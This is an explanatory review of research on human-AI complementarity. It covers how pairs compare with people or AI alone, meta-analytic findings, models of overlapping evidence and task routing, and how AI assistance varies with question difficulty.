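# Human-AI complementarity and task difficulty: when assistance helps people and leaves them in control

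## What do complementarity, difficulty and control mean?

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system together perform a task better than either would alone. The idea comes from research on computer-aided decisions, such as when a doctor reads a scan alongside a classifier's output, a judge sees a predicted risk of reoffending before ruling on bail, or a fact-checker asks a chatbot about a claim. In most of these arrangements, the person makes the decision after seeing the AI's recommendation.

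AI assistance can succeed by one standard and fail by another. An assisted doctor may diagnose better than she did unaided but still worse than the classifier would have done alone. That is the average result across the experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled statistically in *AutoAnalysis*. The average doesn't show whether the result differs between easy and hard tasks, or how much control the person keeps over the outcome. The answers to both questions depend on terms that researchers use in several ways.

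### Two standards for a successful pair

Let H be the share of cases that the person gets right alone, A the share that the AI gets right alone, and T the share that the person gets right with the AI's help. Augmentation requires only that help improves on the unaided person:

T > H

Complementarity requires the pair to beat the AI as well:

T > H and T > A, or equivalently T > max(H, A)

Vaccaro and colleagues call complementarity "synergy". *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses the same word and the same two inequalities. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) measures losses where the others count correct answers, so its test also covers tasks such as pricing a house, where an answer can be off by a little or a lot. The pair's average loss must be smaller than the person's and smaller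 than the AI's. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), however, uses "AI synergy" for the gain over the person alone, T − H, reported in percentage points, and so measures augmentation.

The gap between the two standards can be wide. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, collected earlier studies of AI systems that explain their advice. In one of them, people trying to spot deceptive reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI. The AI alone scored 87.0%, so using it without people would have been better for accuracy. A study can't show this unless it also tests the AI alone. For that reason, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of research on chess, treats a gain over the unaided player as evidence only of augmentation.

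Complementarity is also a weaker result than its name suggests. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that it is purely relative, so a poor judge and a poor AI can achieve it by doing slightly less poorly together than either does alone. Researchers can establish it only afterwards, once they know the right answers. Because it is an average over a set of cases, it can hide failures within the set. For example, a pair might outperform both the person and the AI over a whole test but do worse than the AI alone on the hardest quarter of the questions.

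### Where a joint gain can come from

Suppose the person and the AI answer every case separately. They are both right on some cases, both wrong on others, and on the rest exactly one of them is right. A pair that just picks one of the two answers can gain only on this last group. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) use "complementarity region" to mean the cases that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right.

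A hypothetical perfect chooser takes the correct answer whenever either the person or the AI has it. Its accuracy is A plus the share of cases in the complementarity region. It beats the more accurate of the person and the AI by the smaller of two shares: the cases only the person gets right and the cases only the AI gets right. The cases both get right count equally toward each one's accuracy, so the more accurate one already has the larger of these shares, and the chooser adds the smaller.

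Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured these quantities on 3,957 questions like those people face when overseeing AI systems, such as whether a model is behaving deceptively. The most common answer in committees of three people was right on 62.5% of questions, and the AI's answer was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of questions only the committee was right, and on 15.5% only the AI was. Someone who always chose the correct answer when either gave it would therefore have reached 78.0%, 12.7 points above the AI.

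The size of the region depends on error overlap, the extent to which the person and the AI fail on the same cases. If they are equally accurate and make identical errors, neither can correct the other. The problem is worse with a very strong AI because, as Bansal and colleagues note, the person's errors may include every error the AI makes, which leaves the region empty. Xu and colleagues tested people against a model that outperformed them by 19 points on average and found only 8.9% of items in the region.

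A human-AI pair can do better than the perfect chooser. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that reports no tumour. After combining their information, the pair may conclude that the tumour is benign, an answer neither had proposed. A rule for picking between two finished answers cannot produce such gains, because they require an exchange of information or reasons.

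### Overreliance, under-reliance and calibration

People can err in two ways when deciding whether to accept an AI's answer. Overreliance means accepting the answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. It is easy to eliminate one error by making the other more common. For example, a person who accepts every answer never under-relies on the AI but also accepts all of its mistakes.

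*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) uses a common measure of overreliance, the share of cases with a wrong AI suggestion in which the final decision was also wrong. Under-reliance is the share of cases with a correct suggestion in which the final decision was wrong. This measure of overreliance includes cases that the person would have got wrong anyway. To separate these out, Campagner and colleagues record whether the person's own judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were each right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. In the damaging pattern, the person was right at first but the AI was wrong, and so was the final decision. To detect it, an experimenter has to collect the person's answer before showing the advice, or at least have some other estimate of what the person would have said.

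A person might use confidence to decide when to defer to an AI. An AI or a person is well calibrated if stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Some systems use confidence-based routing, which accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is high and asks a person otherwise. Calibration alone does not make such a system work, for a reason that is easiest to see in a numerical example.

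### Four senses of "hard"

"Hard" can mean at least four things in this literature:

- Few people get the case right without help. Unaided accuracy is the usual measure.
- The case takes a lot of effort, which researchers often gauge by response time.
- Several answers look plausible. This is decision difficulty, and disagreement among unaided people is a measure of it.
- The AI often gets the case wrong.

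Tasks often take more effort when the options are hard to separate. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people comparing two offensive posts took longer when the posts were close in offensiveness. But a task can also take effort without presenting rival answers to weigh. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues gave 23 language models a set of tasks that economists use to make experimental participants work. One task is to count the zeros in a table of 150 zeros and ones, which is tedious for a person but doable with patience. The models counted correctly in 27.2% of trials on average, although they added three numbers correctly every time. These results are specific to the models tested and the experimenters' cap on reasoning length, and the best model still reached 85%. Difficulty for AI changes with each release, unlike difficulty for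 people.

People can also agree on a wrong answer, so low disagreement does not imply high accuracy. If 90% of people give the same answer to a quiz question, disagreement is low, but unaided accuracy is 90% if that answer is correct and at most 10% if it is wrong. Schemes that ask people to seek help when they feel unsure can miss these popular mistakes, because the people making them may not feel unsure. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) describes a related measure for a single person, who answers the same question several times. A nearly even split between the answers indicates a hard choice.

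A researcher also cannot judge a question's difficulty from its surface features. In *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026) tried to predict how much people disagreed when several of them labelled the same sentence pairs. Features such as sentence length and rare words explained less than 5% of the variation in disagreement. Researchers cannot safely trust a language model to guess what people will find hard either. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models did not reliably come closer to the difficulty students experienced, and tended instead to agree with one another.

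How hard a case feels is a poor measure of how often people get it right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, looked at ten pictures from an image-recognition dataset and found that people's confidence differed widely across three that they had classified with equal accuracy. Ten pictures are weak evidence on their own, but *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) also reports fairly low correlations among measures of how hard a question is.

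The distinction between tasks that are hard for people and tasks that are hard for AI matters most for augmentation. In Xu and colleagues' test, people scored 29.7% on questions from BIG-Bench, a mixed collection of reasoning puzzles, and 12.5% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The AI scored 61.6% and 19.3%. By copying the AI's answers, people would have gained about 32 points on the puzzles but only about 7 on the exam, where their own scores were lower.

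### A worked example with 100 cases

Take 100 invented cases and call 50 of them easy and 50 hard according to unaided accuracy. Person and AI answer each one separately.

| | 50 easy cases | 50 hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 42 | 18 |
| Only the AI right | 4 | 16 |
| Only the person right | 3 | 7 |
| Neither right | 1 | 9 |
| **Person alone** | **90%** | **50%** |
| **AI alone** | **92%** | **68%** |
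| **Perfect chooser** | **98%** | **82%** |

The person gets 42 + 3 = 45 of the easy cases right, or 90%, and 18 + 7 = 25 of the hard ones, or 50%. The AI's accuracy also falls on the hard cases, but by 24 points, compared with 40 for the person.

If the person copies the AI every time, accuracy rises from 90% to 92% on the easy cases and from 50% to 68% on the hard ones. T equals A in both columns, so complementarity is zero, and the gains are only the differences between the AI's solo accuracy and the person's. An experimenter who compared only assisted and unaided people would report gains of 2 points on easy cases and 18 on hard ones, and might conclude that collaboration helps most where the work is hardest, although no collaboration took place. The person also accepts all 20 of the AI's wrong answers, including 10 on cases they would have answered correctly alone, 7 of them hard.

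A more independent person may do no better. Suppose that on the hard cases she keeps her own answer in 5 of the 7 cases where only she is right, and accepts the AI's answer in 10 of the 16 where only the AI is right. The pair then gets 18 + 5 + 10 = 33 cases right, or 66%. That is 16 points better than she does alone but 2 points worse than the AI alone, because she corrected 5 of its errors and overruled 6 of its right answers. If the pair can only choose between the person's answer and the AI's, it beats the AI exactly when the person corrects more of the AI's answers than she wrongly overrules.

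The perfect chooser scores 6 points higher than the AI on the easy cases and 14 points higher on the hard ones, and these are the gains she missed. The hard cases offer both more room for complementarity and more augmentation here because of the numbers chosen. If the 7 hard cases that only the person gets right were moved to the bottom row, the hard cases would offer no room for complementarity, while the gain from copying would grow to 32 points.

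The same cases show why calibration is not enough. The AI is right on 80 of the 100 cases. If it reported 80% confidence on every case, it would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but the score would not help the person tell which 20 answers to doubt. It would be too low on the easy cases and too high on the hard ones. To be useful, confidence has to be lower on the AI's errors than on its correct answers.

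### More than the right to the last word

The person who copied every answer made the final decision 100 times, but human control in the fuller sense is the ability to understand, refuse and change a decision that an AI has helped to make. This ability depends on conditions such as time and information, which a formal right of veto does not provide. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether people have it. In one of the arrangements that Shi and colleagues tried, an AI split each question into parts and usually filled in the answers, which raters could review and change. Committees with this help were right on 64.5% of questions, against 62.5% without it. On the questions that the AI alone got wrong, their accuracy was 21.8% with help, against 36.2% without it. The comparison is observational, so the assistance may not account for the whole difference. Control does not guarantee accuracy either,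 because someone who understands a suggestion and rejects it for a reason is in control even if they turn out to be wrong.

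## When do a person and an AI together beat both alone?

On average, a person and an AI together don't beat both alone, at least in experiments. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Each effect size is one measured comparison, so a paper can contribute several if it tests more than one task or scores a task in more than one way. People with AI did better than people without it, by g = 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by g = −0.35.

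Here g means Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores (their standard deviation), with a correction for small samples. This puts exam marks, error rates and minutes on one scale. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, g = 0.53 is a gain of about 5 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person beats about 70% of unaided people. A g of −0.35 on the same test means the pair scored 3.5 points below whichever partner was better alone.

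The gain comes from 451 experiments and the shortfall from 54, so the two figures describe different sets of pairs, and the 54 may differ from the rest in ways that matter. Results also vary widely, and about 94% of the variation behind the −0.35 reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average poorly predicts the result in any particular hospital or office. The average is still fairly robust, since a shortfall of −0.20 remains after removing the eight experiments that fitted the others worst.

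The same team's 2024 meta-analysis covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, mostly with older, non-generative systems. People working with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.64, but underperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The two reviews share almost no studies, so the pattern has held as research moved from classifiers to chatbots. It is unclear whether the shortfall has grown, because the newer estimate's 95% confidence interval (−0.52 to −0.18) includes the older estimate of −0.23.

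Comparing the pair with whichever partner scored higher alone is slightly biased against the pair, because that higher score may be partly due to luck. The bias matters when the person and the AI have similar scores, and hardly at all when one is far ahead.

### The stronger partner

In the 2026 data, the best predictor of how much AI helped people was whether the person or the AI did better alone. People with AI assistance did much better than people without it when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was stronger. In the 2024 review, however, pairs tended to beat both the person alone and the AI alone when the person was stronger, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

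MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* describes one task where the pair did worse than the AI alone and one where it beat both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers who reviewed the studies, thinks that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the averages don't establish it. A much stronger AI also tends to leave fewer cases where a person can correct it, so even excellent judgement about when to trust it would add less.

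Pairs also showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.005) and did better relative to the stronger partner (p = 0.031) when the person and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. The second result is weak evidence because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments with divided labour may also have differed in other ways. In 2024 the reviewers had found positive complementarity on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, and negative results on decisions, but only about a tenth of the papers looked at creation.

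AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 review, including searching, screening, reading papers and extracting numbers. The human authors checked 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent built on a different company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers. That is reassuring about the extracted numbers, but two models can misread an experimental design in the same way. The review also left out unpublished work and anything not in English. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, so the 0.53 estimate may be somewhat too high. A test for the same problem in the −0.35 estimate was not significant (p = 0.098).

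### Did the experiments let people learn?

The most direct challenge to the discouraging average came in the same month, when a Max Planck Neuroscience press release, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), called that verdict overly pessimistic. The paper behind it, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded what each had allowed its participants to learn.

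It was not much. The typical participant came for one session, had no practice and made about 30 decisions without finding out which were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any feedback on the correct answer, only three of those followed how people's use of the AI changed over the session, and none compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment. Berger and colleagues therefore had to compare across studies. They estimated the pair's advantage over the better partner according to whether people got feedback and whether the AI explained its advice:

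| Conditions | Effect sizes | g against the better partner | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

They think explanations help people who can check them against outcomes but mostly mislead people who can't. Feedback without explanations made no clear difference.

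Only the −0.31 in the table is clearly different from zero. The encouraging 0.30 comes from 24 effect sizes in four studies, and its interval includes zero. The evidence for a difference between the last two rows is stronger (0.60, with a 97% probability of being positive), but those studies differed in task and participants as well as in feedback. Berger and colleagues say that experiments are needed to settle the causal question. Their recoding does establish that the 2024 average describes people in their first half-hour with an unfamiliar system, so that average can't show how a radiologist performs after a year with the same software.

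Learning may also help less than the press release suggests. In three studies with data on every decision, participants who had useful signals learned to follow a better-performing AI. That raises the pair's accuracy towards the AI's. To exceed it, people have to learn where the AI is wrong, which is harder and requires cases in which they know better. The reanalysis also doesn't change the 2026 figure, since it covers the older experiments. Stefan Herzog, one of the paper's lead researchers, points out in the press release that a chatbot's answers can be wrong and so can't replace independent feedback.

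*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a small tournament study, gives some support to the view that people and AI can do better together than alone. In the study, 23 players and 16 AI agents answered quiz questions over 24 games. The AI agents beat the human teams, but the collaboration "exceeded the sum of its parts", and players improved over four rounds of about two hours each.

### How different the errors must be

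Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how much a person's and an AI's errors can overlap if the two together are to beat both alone. To exclude interaction, they had 145 participants sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high, without seeing any AI answers. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same photographs, and a statistical model then combined the participants' and networks' answers.

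They also used a different test of success. A second opinion of any kind usually helps, so they asked whether a person plus a network beats two people and also beats two networks. In their model each judge has a signal strength, a, which is how far the evidence for the right category stands out from the noise. Any two judges have a correlation, ρ, which is high if they find the same categories convincing for the same pictures. If the noise is equal, the strength of a merged pair of person (H) and machine (M) is

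√[(a<sub>H</sub>² + a<sub>M</sub>² − 2ρ a<sub>H</sub> a<sub>M</sub>) / (1 − ρ²)]

For two judges of the same kind and strength, this simplifies to a√[2 / (1 + ρ)]. A person and an AI together outperform two people or two AIs if their combined strength exceeds that of both other pairs.

When a person and a network are equally strong, pairing them beats pairing two people or two networks if the correlation between person and network is lower than the correlation within either of the other pairs. In the experiment, person and network correlated at about 0.4, two people at about 0.7, and two networks at 0.65 to 0.75. A low correlation is not enough when one side is much stronger. At the correlations Steyvers and colleagues used for their predictions (0.33, 0.62 and 0.71), the network's signal has to be roughly 0.8 to 1.4 times as strong as the person's for the mixed pair to beat both others.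 AlexNet, the weakest of the five networks, sometimes fell below that range, and adding it to a person was then no better than adding a second person.

Beating the better partner working alone is an easier test. By the same formula, the combined pair ties with the stronger judge only if ρ equals the weaker judge's strength divided by the stronger judge's. At any other value of ρ, the pair does better, though sometimes only slightly. Berger and colleagues say that complementarity is well documented wherever researchers combine independent judgements statistically.

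This narrows down the cause of the shortfall in the meta-analyses. If people had nothing to add to the AI, a sensible way of combining the two would do as well as the AI alone. The average pair does worse than the better partner, so something goes wrong when people do the combining. Part of the problem may be missing information. When Steyvers and colleagues used a model to merge human and AI answers, the merged answers were right on 74.8% of the most distorted pictures if the model used both sides' confidence and typical mistakes, and on 63.6% if it used only their answers.

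### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation of what goes wrong. In its example, a doctor doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already takes into account the test results she has read, so she treats its agreement as independent evidence when it is partly based on the same results. Economists call this error correlation neglect.

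The harm that can come from neglecting the correlation between a person's judgment and an AI's depends on how much evidence the two share. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm on 1% of healthy patients. One alarm puts the chance of disease at only 6.5%. Two alarms from independent evidence put it at 83.1%, which may be enough to start treatment when one alarm would not be. If the AI's alarm merely repeats the doctor's because both come from the same smudge on the same scan, the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who neglects the correlation believes it is 83%.

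The full model is about estimating a quantity, such as the price of a house, where the loss is the square of the error. The world holds many small clues to the answer. The person has some, the AI has some, and some are in both collections. Precision measures how much a source knows, and it rises with the number of clues. The model has four quantities:

- τ<sub>0</sub> is the precision of what is known before anyone looks at a clue.
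- τ<sub>H</sub> is the precision of the person's own information.
- τ<sub>A</sub> is the precision of the AI's information, and stands for its capability.
- λ is the overlap, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

A person who knew exactly which clues were repeated would use only the new ones. For her the AI could never do harm, and the AI alone would never be the better choice. Every failure in the model therefore comes from misuse. The person whom Amin and colleagues study knows how precise both sources are but takes them to be independent. The expected losses are then:

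- **Person alone:** 1 / (τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)
- **AI alone:** 1 / (τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>)
- **Person with AI:** 1/S + 2λτ<sub>A</sub>/S², where S = τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>

In the last line, 1/S is the loss she would have if the sources were independent. The other term is the extra loss from their overlap, which is zero when λ is zero.

Comparing the first and third lines gives the point at which the AI becomes good enough to help:

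τ<sub>A</sub> > (τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)(2λ − 1)

If less than half of the AI's information is old news to the person, the right-hand side is negative and even a feeble AI helps. Above one half, a weak AI makes her worse, because it brings little that is new and she counts the rest twice. Comparing the second and third lines gives the point at which the AI alone does better than the person using it:

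τ<sub>A</sub> > [τ<sub>H</sub> − 2λτ<sub>0</sub> + √((τ<sub>H</sub> − 2λτ<sub>0</sub>)² + 8λτ<sub>H</sub>(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>))] / 4λ

Complementarity occupies the range between the two thresholds. With τ<sub>0</sub> and τ<sub>H</sub> both set to 1, the formulas give:

| Overlap | AI helps above a precision of | AI alone is best above |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | 1.55 |
| 67% | 0.68 | 1.10 |
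| 85% | no useful level | 1.00 |

More overlap narrows the range from both ends, and in this example the range disappears at 75% overlap. At 85% overlap, combining a person with an equally good AI produces a loss of 0.52, compared with 0.50 for either alone.

Above the upper threshold, an assisted person can still do better than she would alone but worse than the AI. Both of Vaccaro and colleagues' averages show this pattern. That doesn't show that double counting is the cause, since people who sometimes ignored good advice would produce the same pattern. Amin and colleagues ran no experiment and leave measuring overlap in real occupations to later work.

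They conclude that automation is inevitable if AI improves and people's use of it doesn't. They argue that an AI that gathers more clues from the same pool picks up familiar and unfamiliar ones in a constant ratio, so progress raises τ<sub>A</sub>, leaves λ unchanged, and eventually takes the AI past the upper threshold. This holds only if the pool is rich enough. In the model, the AI can't access some clues, such as what a doctor notices at the bedside. If the person has enough of these, the AI can use every clue available to it and still not reach the threshold. Teaching people to recognise repeated evidence would also raise the threshold, which gives a precise role to the learning that Berger and colleagues argue for.

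*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a follow-up from November 2026, models a person who may give the AI's signal more or less weight than it deserves. Assistance can start to do harm at an overlap of 1 − β/2, where β is the weight the person gives the signal relative to the correct weight. With the correct weight, β = 1, this is one-half, as in the original model. Someone who gives the AI half the weight it deserves is safe up to an overlap of 75%, so a bit of undertrust protects against double counting. But undertrust also makes less use of a strong AI, and the AI alone starts to do better sooner. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, an MIT press release, advises warning people about the AI where they neglect overlap badly and encouraging them to use it where they don't. Following this advice would require knowing how much overlap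 there is, which nobody has measured.

### Which tasks to automate, assist or leave alone

So far the choice has been one arrangement for a whole job. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, make the choice task by task. For a given task, let A and H be the chances that the AI and the person are right alone. Let r be the chance that a person who would have been wrong takes up correct advice, and w the chance that a person who would have been right gives in to wrong advice. The assisted person is then right with probability

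A[H + r(1 − H)] + (1 − A)H(1 − w)

The result depends on R, the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's odds, [A/(1 − A)] / [H/(1 − H)]. The person does better with advice than alone if R > w/r. The AI alone does better than the advised person if R > (1 − w)/(1 − r).

Suppose people working alone are right on 70% of tasks of a given type. With advice, they accept a correct answer 60% of the time when they would otherwise be wrong, and a wrong answer 30% of the time when they would otherwise be right. If the AI's accuracy is below about 54%, the person should work alone. If it is between 54% and 80%, the person should work with the AI's advice, and if it is higher, the AI should work alone. The width of the middle range depends on how well people can tell good advice from bad. If they accept both equally often, the range disappears, because their accuracy with advice falls between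 their own and the AI's.

Fügener and colleagues tried the scheme on data from their earlier experiment, in which online workers matched each of 100 images to one of ten classes, such as dog breeds. 146 workers had no help and 160 saw the AI's suggestion. The AI was right on 77 images. A single unaided person was right on about 68 and a single advised person on about 80, so a person and the AI together did slightly better than either alone.

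The average combines images on which the AI's advice made people less accurate, those where the AI was least certain, with images on which it helped. Fügener and colleagues fitted straight lines relating people's accuracy to the AI's certainty, which is the probability it assigned to its own answer. Based on those lines, when the AI is 30% certain, people are right 53% of the time without advice and 46% with it. When it is 70% certain, they are right 66% of the time without advice and 76% with it.

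The scheme uses this by sorting images according to how certain the AI is. With enough labour for one person per image, it gave the 64 images on which the AI was most certain to the AI alone, the next 16 to one person each with AI advice, and the last 20 to groups of people. In simulation, accuracy was 19.5 percentage points higher than with one unaided person per image. Advising everybody raised it by 11.7 points, and automating everything by 8.9. Almost 17 of the scheme's 19.5 points came from letting the AI replace people on suitable images, and 3 more came from moving the freed workers elsewhere. The advice itself reduced the gain by 0.4 points.

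The gain again depends on whether people and AI are good at different images. Fügener and colleagues repeated the simulation with subgroups of their data. The scheme gained 24 points where people and AI were good at different images, and 9 where they were good at the same ones. When the AI was much stronger, sorting gained 25.6 points and full automation 25.9, so there was no reason to sort. These are simulations on 100 images from 2019, and live tests of sending cases to people have their own difficulties. The model also assumes that a person's chance of being right on a given image doesn't depend on whether the AI is right, which rules out the double counting that concerns Amin and colleagues.

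### Is beating both the right test?

All of this work treats complementarity as the goal. Ferrario and colleagues doubt that it is an adequate one. They object that the standard is purely relative, that an average can hide failures, and that complementarity lacks a proper theory. The usual explanation is that people and AI have different information and abilities, but that is true of nearly any two collaborators and doesn't explain how the two reconcile their answers.

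Another objection is that researchers can apply this standard only afterwards, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to believe the AI about the patient in front of her. What they find may not even hold for next month's patients if the software or the doctor changes.

People also want more from a decision than accuracy. A person and an AI together can be more accurate than either alone and still make more mistakes about one group of patients, or exhaust the person who has to monitor the AI. The standard also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time and effort it takes. A gain of a tenth of a point that takes an hour of deliberation per case counts as complementarity just as much as halving the errors with no extra time or effort.

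Ferrario and colleagues propose keeping the idea of complementarity but giving it a smaller role. They draw on computational reliabilism, a position in epistemology which holds that a person is justified in accepting a computation's output if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it usually gives adequate results in the kind of case at hand. They treat the person, the AI and their fixed procedure for working together as a single process. A history of complementarity is then evidence that this process is reliable, and in particular that it was more reliable than either partner would have been alone.

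Complementarity is only evidence in favor of trusting a pair's diagnosis, and Ferrario and colleagues say it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Someone deciding whether to accept the diagnosis should also ask whether the procedure has been validated on patients like this one, whether the staff are trained in how the AI fails, and whether anybody checks the AI's performance after an update. Ferrario and colleagues add that researchers should look for efficient complementarity, a gain that doesn't depend on burdening the person with endless checking.

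This deals reasonably well with the objection about timing, since a patient who can't verify today's diagnosis can still ask about the record of the process that produced it. It helps less when the evidence conflicts, such as when a human-AI pair has an excellent record but nobody monitors the AI's updates, because Ferrario and colleagues give no rule for weighing the considerations and think the weights depend on context.

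They also consider an AI that never errs. Complementarity is impossible in this case because no pair can beat the AI. But when a person always defers to it, they still count the process as reliable, at least to a degree that depends on the context. The patient may then have good grounds to accept the result, even though the person who signed it did not make it more accurate.

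## Does AI help people most on the hardest tasks?

AI helps people more on harder exam-style questions, up to a point. In November 2026 Riedl and Weidmann reported that people gain most from AI on the questions they most often get wrong alone. In the raw scores behind that result, however, the gain grows as questions get harder for people, then seems to shrink where they are hard for the AI too. Customer-support work shows a similar pattern, while a forecasting experiment shows no consistent pattern.

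Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed an experiment from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). It used 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of language models: 228 in mathematics at three levels, 84 in physics and 84 on moral scenarios. American online workers answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, for $5 plus ten cents per correct answer. Each worker was randomly assigned either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. About half the workers tried each of the nine questions alone before opening the chat, and the others went straight to it. Workers could not paste a question into the chat, so they had to type it out or rephrase it.

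### Separating the question from the person

Someone might do well with AI because they are good at algebra, because they are good at using a chatbot, or because they happened to draw easy questions. A simple average can't tell these apart. Riedl and Weidmann separated them with item response theory, a method for comparing people who have answered different questions. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A log-odds of 0 means a 50% chance, and 1.1 means 75%. Their model is:

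log-odds of a correct answer = θ − β when working alone, and κ − (β + γ) when working with AI

Here θ is a person's ability alone and κ is their ability with AI. β is the question's difficulty for people working alone, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when they have the AI. For example, someone with θ = 0 working alone has a 27% chance of correctly answering a question with β = 1. If κ = 1.4 and γ = 0, their chance with AI is 60%.

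Three answers are too few to estimate precisely how good a person is alone, so the model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average. Riedl and Weidmann therefore make claims only about the 667 people as a group.

Working alone, people got 55.5% of the questions right. GPT-4o raised their chance of a correct answer by 24 percentage points on average and Llama by 16, although the uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap. People who used the AI always did so in their second round, but practice doesn't explain their gains. Those who worked alone in both rounds did slightly worse in the second, probably because they were tired.

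The fitted model also gives an estimate of how often the AI would turn a wrong answer into a right one, and how often it would do the opposite:

| Share of all answers | GPT-4o, easiest tenth | GPT-4o, hardest tenth | Llama, easiest tenth | Llama, hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong alone, right with AI | 19% | 38% | 17% | 31% |
| Right alone, wrong with AI | 7% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Net gain | 12 points | 28 points | 7 points | 17 points |

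The net gain more than doubles from the easiest questions to the hardest. But people also switch from right answers to wrong ones more often on hard questions, even though they have fewer right answers to lose. A person who would have got a hard question right alone is therefore much more likely to switch to a wrong answer than someone who would have got an easy one right.

These switch rates are simulated and are probably too high in both directions. Chang and colleagues also counted switches directly, among workers who answered each question alone before opening the chat. With AI, 54% of these workers' wrong answers became right and 10% of their right answers became wrong. The simulated rates are about 70% and 15% with GPT-4o, and about 60% and 21% with Llama. Some of the gap may be due to people sticking with an answer once they had committed to it.

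### A peak in the middle

The three levels of mathematics allow a check that doesn't depend on the model. These are the scores of people who went straight to the chatbot, set against those of people working alone:

| | Alone | With GPT-4o | Gain | Alone | With Llama | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 78% | 92% | 14 | 81% | 86% | 5 |
| High school | 41% | 70% | 29 | 45% | 62% | 17 |
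| College | 28% | 52% | 24 | 40% | 46% | 6 |

Both models helped most with high-school mathematics, where people were weak but the AI was still fairly strong. When Chang and colleagues gave the models the questions directly and let them write out their reasoning, GPT-4o got 85% of the high-school questions and 73% of the college ones right, while Llama got 64% and 41%. At college level, Llama was no better than the people it was meant to help, and it helped them little.

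There were only 38 college questions, so neither drop from high school to college is clearly more than chance. The table is still a reason to be cautious about saying that AI helps most on the hardest tasks. Riedl and Weidmann fitted a straight line to the gains, which can't show whether they peak before the hardest tasks.

How much people gained also depended on the subject. GPT-4o raised physics scores from 55% to 84%, but moral scenarios scores only from 73% to 79%, a rise that could be chance. People using Llama got 72% of the moral scenarios right, compared with 79% without it. That fall could also be chance, but a fall is what one would expect, since Llama by itself got only 49% right.

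### Were people just copying?

Riedl and Weidmann argue that people did more than copy the AI. On its own, Llama scored 39% by their measure, well below the average person, but people improved when they used it.

They also divided the questions into those the AI could solve alone, which it got right more than half the time, and those it couldn't. AI help raised people's log-odds of answering correctly by an average of 1.40 on the questions the AI could solve and 0.80 on the ones it couldn't. Someone with a 50% chance of answering correctly alone would rise to about 80% and 69%, respectively. People who gained a lot on one set also tended to gain a lot on the other, with a correlation of 0.80.

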